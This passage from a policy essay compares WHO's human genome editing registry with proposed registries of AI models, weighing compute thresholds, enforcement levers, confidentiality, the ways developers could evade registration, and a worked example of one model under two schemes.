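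Very little about the framework is public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The framework is nearly the opposite of the HGE Registry, which anyone can read and which gives WHO no power over the trials it lists.

### Who cites the WHO registry

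No published proposal for registering AI appears to cite the HGE Registry, either as a model or as a mistake to avoid.

McKernon and colleagues compare their proposed register with the FDA's lists of drugs, medical devices and food facilities, the EU's registration of chemicals, the US registry of products that contain nuclear material, and the American programme that tracks who holds dangerous pathogens and toxins. Their closest examples to WHO are clinical trial registries. They cite the EU Clinical Trials Register as one of several registries that collect a product's intended use, and the FDA's penalties for breaking the rules of ClinicalTrials.gov as a precedent for fines. Both registries supply records to WHO's platform, so McKernon and colleagues draw on the HGE Registry's sources without mentioning it. This may be because they wanted examples backed by a government's legal powers,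 which WHO lacks.

That explanation doesn't work for Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, who do not mention the WHO registry in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. They want an international body that could start work without a treaty, and WHO built its registry without one. Their Global AI Observatory would keep a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects and a database of incidents. They also discuss registers of expected applications, of how systems have performed in the countries that use them, and of where data, code and models came from. They count ethical conditions for publishing research among the tools of soft law, and the WHO committee relied on journals in much the same way.

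Some writers compare AI with genome editing but cite WHO for reasons other than its registry. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, uses genetic engineering as one of four precedents for AI. The report cites the WHO committee's 2021 report for stopping short of a moratorium on heritable editing, and its history of the field omits the registry. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) takes its case studies from aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and finance. The company later included genome editing as one of eight fields in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*.

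Two former members of the WHO committee, who would probably be among the people most likely to recommend its registry, have discussed AI governance without mentioning it. Alta Charo, a law professor, was Microsoft's guest in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a 2025 podcast by Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz. Her main lesson for AI was that, in American law, "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." That approach is slightly at odds with the HGE Registry, which selects trials by the technology they use. Jamie Metzl writes that AI raises the same questions of governance as genome editing. He recalls the committee's framework and complains that "far too little has happened" since.

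The committee itself came closest to suggesting the registry as a model for AI. In its 2021 report, published by WHO, it wrote of the standing group of experts it had proposed for the registry, "This monitoring process could also serve as a model for other emerging technologies." The remark does not name AI, and it concerns that proposal, not the keyword-filtered list that WHO launched.

The report's foreword lists AI, along with gene editing and big data, among the new fields that should inform WHO's guidance. The committee also wanted the United Nations to set up a working group on "frontier technologies" in general. It left open whether future work should cover only human genome editing or emerging technologies more broadly.

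## Which parts of the WHO design would work for AI

The committee thought other fields could copy its monitoring scheme. How well the scheme would suit AI depends partly on how similar AI is to genome editing. According to Vermeer, companies lead development in both fields but look to national and international bodies for guiding principles, and researchers themselves are often the ones who point out the dangers. Both fields also attract large research budgets, high hopes and scientists from many countries.

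The differences matter more for a registry. Genetic engineers nearly always work with physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, and strict laws already govern trials on patients. AI developers produce code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which are easy to copy. Genetic engineers also broadly agreed on the risks, even when they disagreed about the response, while AI researchers disagree about the risks themselves. Vermeer adds that AI has military uses and genetic engineering does not, but this judgement reflects biotechnology policy in 1975 and excludes biological weapons.

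Vermeer thinks the approach to genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. Today's frontier models are expensive to train, which makes them more like nuclear technology. But a precedent that fits AI poorly can still be informative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and argues that it is important to learn why a successful policy would fail for AI.

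### Pooling existing records

WHO launched its registry five months after calling for one because its platform had been collecting trial records since 2005. A body wanting to pool AI filings today could start with the European Commission's list of models with systemic risk, China's list of accepted services and New York City's list of the tools its agencies use. It would get almost nothing from the US federal government, which keeps its arrangement mostly secret.

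Pooling AI records would be confusing because the Commission lists models, the Chinese regulator lists services and New York lists tools, so one model could appear under several names. WHO has a milder version of this problem. Jurić and colleagues found six of their 81 trials in both the American and the European registry. According to WHO's *ICTRP search portal*, the platform groups records of the same trial, and sponsors can apply for a Universal Trial Number. An AI pool could give each model a number, which companies would include in the filing for every product built on it. China already does part of this by making apps display the filing number of the model they use.

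A shared AI record would need at least these fields:

- the developer's legal name;
- the model's name, version and number, and the number of any model it was built from;
- the dates when training and public access began;
- the training computation, at least as a range;
- the authority that holds the full filing, with a link to whatever is public.

WHO marks a trial as prospective if its registration date comes before its first enrolment date. An AI pool could compare filing dates with training or release dates in the same way. This check would take very little work and no judgement, but it only works if developers give true dates.

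People may not fill in a registry's fields even after the fields are agreed. *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization minimum data* examined 21 registries between 2005 and 2007. Among the 11 that published guidelines, the median registry covered 14 of WHO's 20 required items. In a sample of 610 records, only 30% had the key clinical and methodological fields complete. These figures come from the early years of trial registration, but AI registration is at an even earlier stage.

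Pooling is therefore worth copying later, because the AI body could build its website in five months but would not have the 14 years of national record-keeping that made WHO's list useful on its first day.

### What counts as one entry

A trial has a protocol, a start date and usually an end, but a developer may retrain an AI model repeatedly, and customers may adapt it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy the model.

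A single trial can involve several products, though, and its plan can change. Li and Li describe a trial for urea cycle disorders, a group of inherited metabolic diseases, in which doctors will design a different gene editor for each of seven patients. These editors share one registry entry, as a family of AI models might. In another trial, the sponsor cut the planned enrolment from five patients to one before recruiting anybody. Li and Li could tell this trial from ones that had ended early only because the American registry keeps every past version of a record. An AI registry should do the same, since its entries would change more often.

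The closest thing in AI to a clinical trial is a training run, which has a plan, a budget and a start date. Registering training runs would give officials early notice but little information about the products people later build. Registering products would provide that information, but later, and would require far more filings. If every product filing included the model's registry number, officials could trace a faulty product back to its training run, unless someone had copied the weights and omitted the number.

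McKernon and colleagues propose requiring a full new filing for a model family only after growth of about 20%. Under this rule, five successive versions, each 15% larger than the last, would double the model's size without triggering a full filing (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). The twice-yearly updates would reveal some of this growth, and a model released more than two years after the family was first registered would have to be registered in a new family. But it would be simpler to measure growth from the last full filing.

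### Keywords and compute thresholds

Results from a keyword search depend on what sponsors wrote and where the searcher looks. Li and Li found 212 records when they searched only the field describing the treatment, and 285 when they searched whole records for the same terms. A compute threshold avoids this problem. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train is above the European threshold whether its developer calls it a "foundation model" or a "writing assistant". But outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for how much computation was used, whereas they can read a trial record themselves.

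Mistakes in a keyword list are much easier to fix than mistakes in a compute threshold. WHO can add a word to its list, search again, and find trials it has missed for years, because the records already exist. A compute threshold determines which information is collected in the first place, so a government that lowers its threshold learns nothing about older models until their developers file.

Compute thresholds also miss most research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with fewer than eight high-end AI chips, or about 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. A register of large training runs would include the model that uses a new method, but not the experiments that led to it.

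An AI registry could use both filters, with a threshold to decide who must file and a search to pick out worrying filings. McKernon and colleagues take a step in this direction by suggesting a lower threshold for fields such as biological weapons, but someone would have to judge whether a model's training data came mainly from such a field.

### Who could make companies register

WHO relied on journals and funders to get researchers to register, and this worked only partly, even for academics. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* found that the journal editors' policy "did not result in better registry data". Researchers registered because they had to, and many filled in their entries poorly.

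Journals have little power over AI companies, which can announce models on their own websites. Professional pressure is also weaker in AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist quoted in Axios' *Pressure mounts to keep tabs on powerful biotechnologies*, hopes that scientists will enforce standards where international bodies cannot. That is hard to expect from scientists whose employers are racing each other. Vermeer notes that even many of the people who wrote or signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it.

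Access to markets is the strongest substitute. A company cannot hide a model that it sells widely, and the European Union can fine a seller that fails to notify it. But market access does not help with models that a company keeps for its own use.

Cloud providers could act earlier, by refusing to start a large training job without a registration number. They already know who their customers are and how many chips each one rents. But some providers also develop AI or invest in companies that do, so they would be policing themselves or their partners. This check would also miss developers that train models in their own data centres.

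Governments could also require a registration number in their own contracts, which is the nearest equivalent to a research funder's conditions. Many ministries could probably do this without a new law, but it would affect only companies that want to sell to the government. WHO's committee counts health insurers' coverage decisions and liability insurance among the informal ways of governing genome editing. For AI, an insurer could refuse to cover a business that uses an unregistered model, though this would work only where businesses expect to be sued.

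Government contracts would be the quickest way to start, but they are too narrow to rely on. A serious scheme would need market access rules for released models, and cloud providers or data centre inspections for unreleased ones.

### Public or confidential

Anyone can read trial records, so outsiders can check WHO's work. A reporter found He Jiankui's entry, and Jurić and colleagues could estimate how many trials the registry misses without asking for access. If an AI register were confidential, only officials could find its mistakes, and they might prefer not to publicise them.

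The risk of helping criminals is still a good reason for secrecy. McKernon and colleagues also worry that publishing a model's size and computation would encourage rivals to race. This concern is less convincing because some companies publish these figures anyway.

A register can be partly public and partly confidential. WHO marks whether each trial has results, separately from the results themselves. An AI register could likewise publish the developer's name, the model, the filing date, a range for the computation and whether the developer had submitted safety tests, while keeping the tests themselves confidential. The public still could not tell whether the tests were any good. Companies would also object to revealing models they had not yet announced. Officials could hold back each entry until the model's release, but then the public would lose any early warning.

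### Evasion and false legitimacy

Critics of registries often object that only responsible people register. The WHO committee partly agreed, saying that publishing all studies would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists (Medical Xpress, 2021). He Jiankui did register, but only once he wanted to publish.

Scher replies to this in a proposal for something much stricter than a registry. The proposal assumes an international agreement that halts work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and makes some AI research illegal. Organisations able to do such research would submit their plans in advance, and the authorities would screen them, perhaps automatically. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental breaches, but it would also take away the excuse that a breach was accidental. If forbidden research went ahead, either the authorities had wrongly cleared it or someone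 had bypassed registration, which is "itself a flagrant violation".

A registry can help establish blame if the law requires companies to register models above a clear threshold. A leaked document or a product on sale can then prove that a company broke the law by not registering, even if nobody can show that the model did any harm. A trial's absence from the HGE Registry doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the registry's search may have missed it.

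A registry is a poor way to detect hidden projects, because somebody still has to notice that an entry is missing. Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best way to find hidden projects. One suggestion is to pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also concedes that it is hard to predict what a line of research will lead to, so even an honest plan might turn out to be wrong.

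Existing law also supports a genome editing registry more than it would an AI registry. WHO's governance framework cites a survey of policies in 96 countries, of which 70 prohibited heritable editing, five more prohibited it with exceptions and none clearly permitted it. Anyone who hid such a trial was therefore probably already breaking the law. Training a large AI model is legal almost everywhere, so failing to register one would have to be an offence in its own right, with a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. The framework also warns that researchers may deliberately take harmful work to countries with little oversight. An AI company could do this more easily than a clinic because its customers wouldn't have to travel.

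Registration can also make a bad product look good, as it did for the stem cell clinics. McKernon and colleagues suggest that registered models carry a "stamp of approval", though registration would not mean that anyone had approved the model. They compare the stamp to the padlock that browsers show beside a web address, but fraudulent websites can get the padlock too. A plain registration number, with a note that nobody has checked the model's safety, would be less misleading.

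### One model, two schemes

Suppose a company plans a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training it would take 3 × 10^25 operations. The company trains the model over 90 days at a steady pace, in its own data centre, in a country that requires no filing. Training passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations on day 30. On day 180 the company releases the model worldwide, including in Europe. On day 240 a customer launches an app built on the model and registers it with a national authority as a "patient messaging assistant".

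The WHO-style list in this example is a public website that searches existing public filings for the terms "foundation model" and "large language model". The mandatory filing follows the European rules.

| Stage | WHO-style list: what everyone learns | Mandatory filing: what the regulator learns | Mandatory filing: what an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: training starts | Nothing | The developer's name and evidence that the run will pass 10^25 | Nothing |
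| Day 30: run passes 10^25 | Nothing | Nothing new, if the developer has already notified | Nothing |
| Day 180: release | Nothing, because nobody has filed | How the developer tested and secured the model, if the regulator asks | The model's name, once the regulator lists it |
| Day 240: customer's app | Nothing, because the filing contains neither search term | Little, unless someone reports a serious incident | Nothing about the app |

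The company notifies the regulator early because it planned to use 3 × 10^25 operations and so knew from the start that it would cross the threshold. Even if it claimed not to have known, it would have to notify the regulator by day 44, two weeks after crossing. Readers could find the app in the WHO-style list if the customer had written "large language model" in the filing, but they still would not learn how much computation went into the model.

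The threshold matters as much as the scheme. Under McKernon and colleagues' example thresholds, the company would not have to file, because the model is below all three general limits. If the model were trained mainly on DNA sequences, the lower limit for high-risk fields would apply, and the company would have to file before day 180. An outsider could then find out only that the model was registered.

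If the company tells nobody about the model, a WHO-style list would look the same as if the model did not exist. Under the European rules, the regulator would have a case from day 180, when it could see that the model was on sale with no notice on file, but it would still need evidence of the model's size. If the company uses the model only in-house, neither scheme would reveal it without an informant or an inspection of the data centre.
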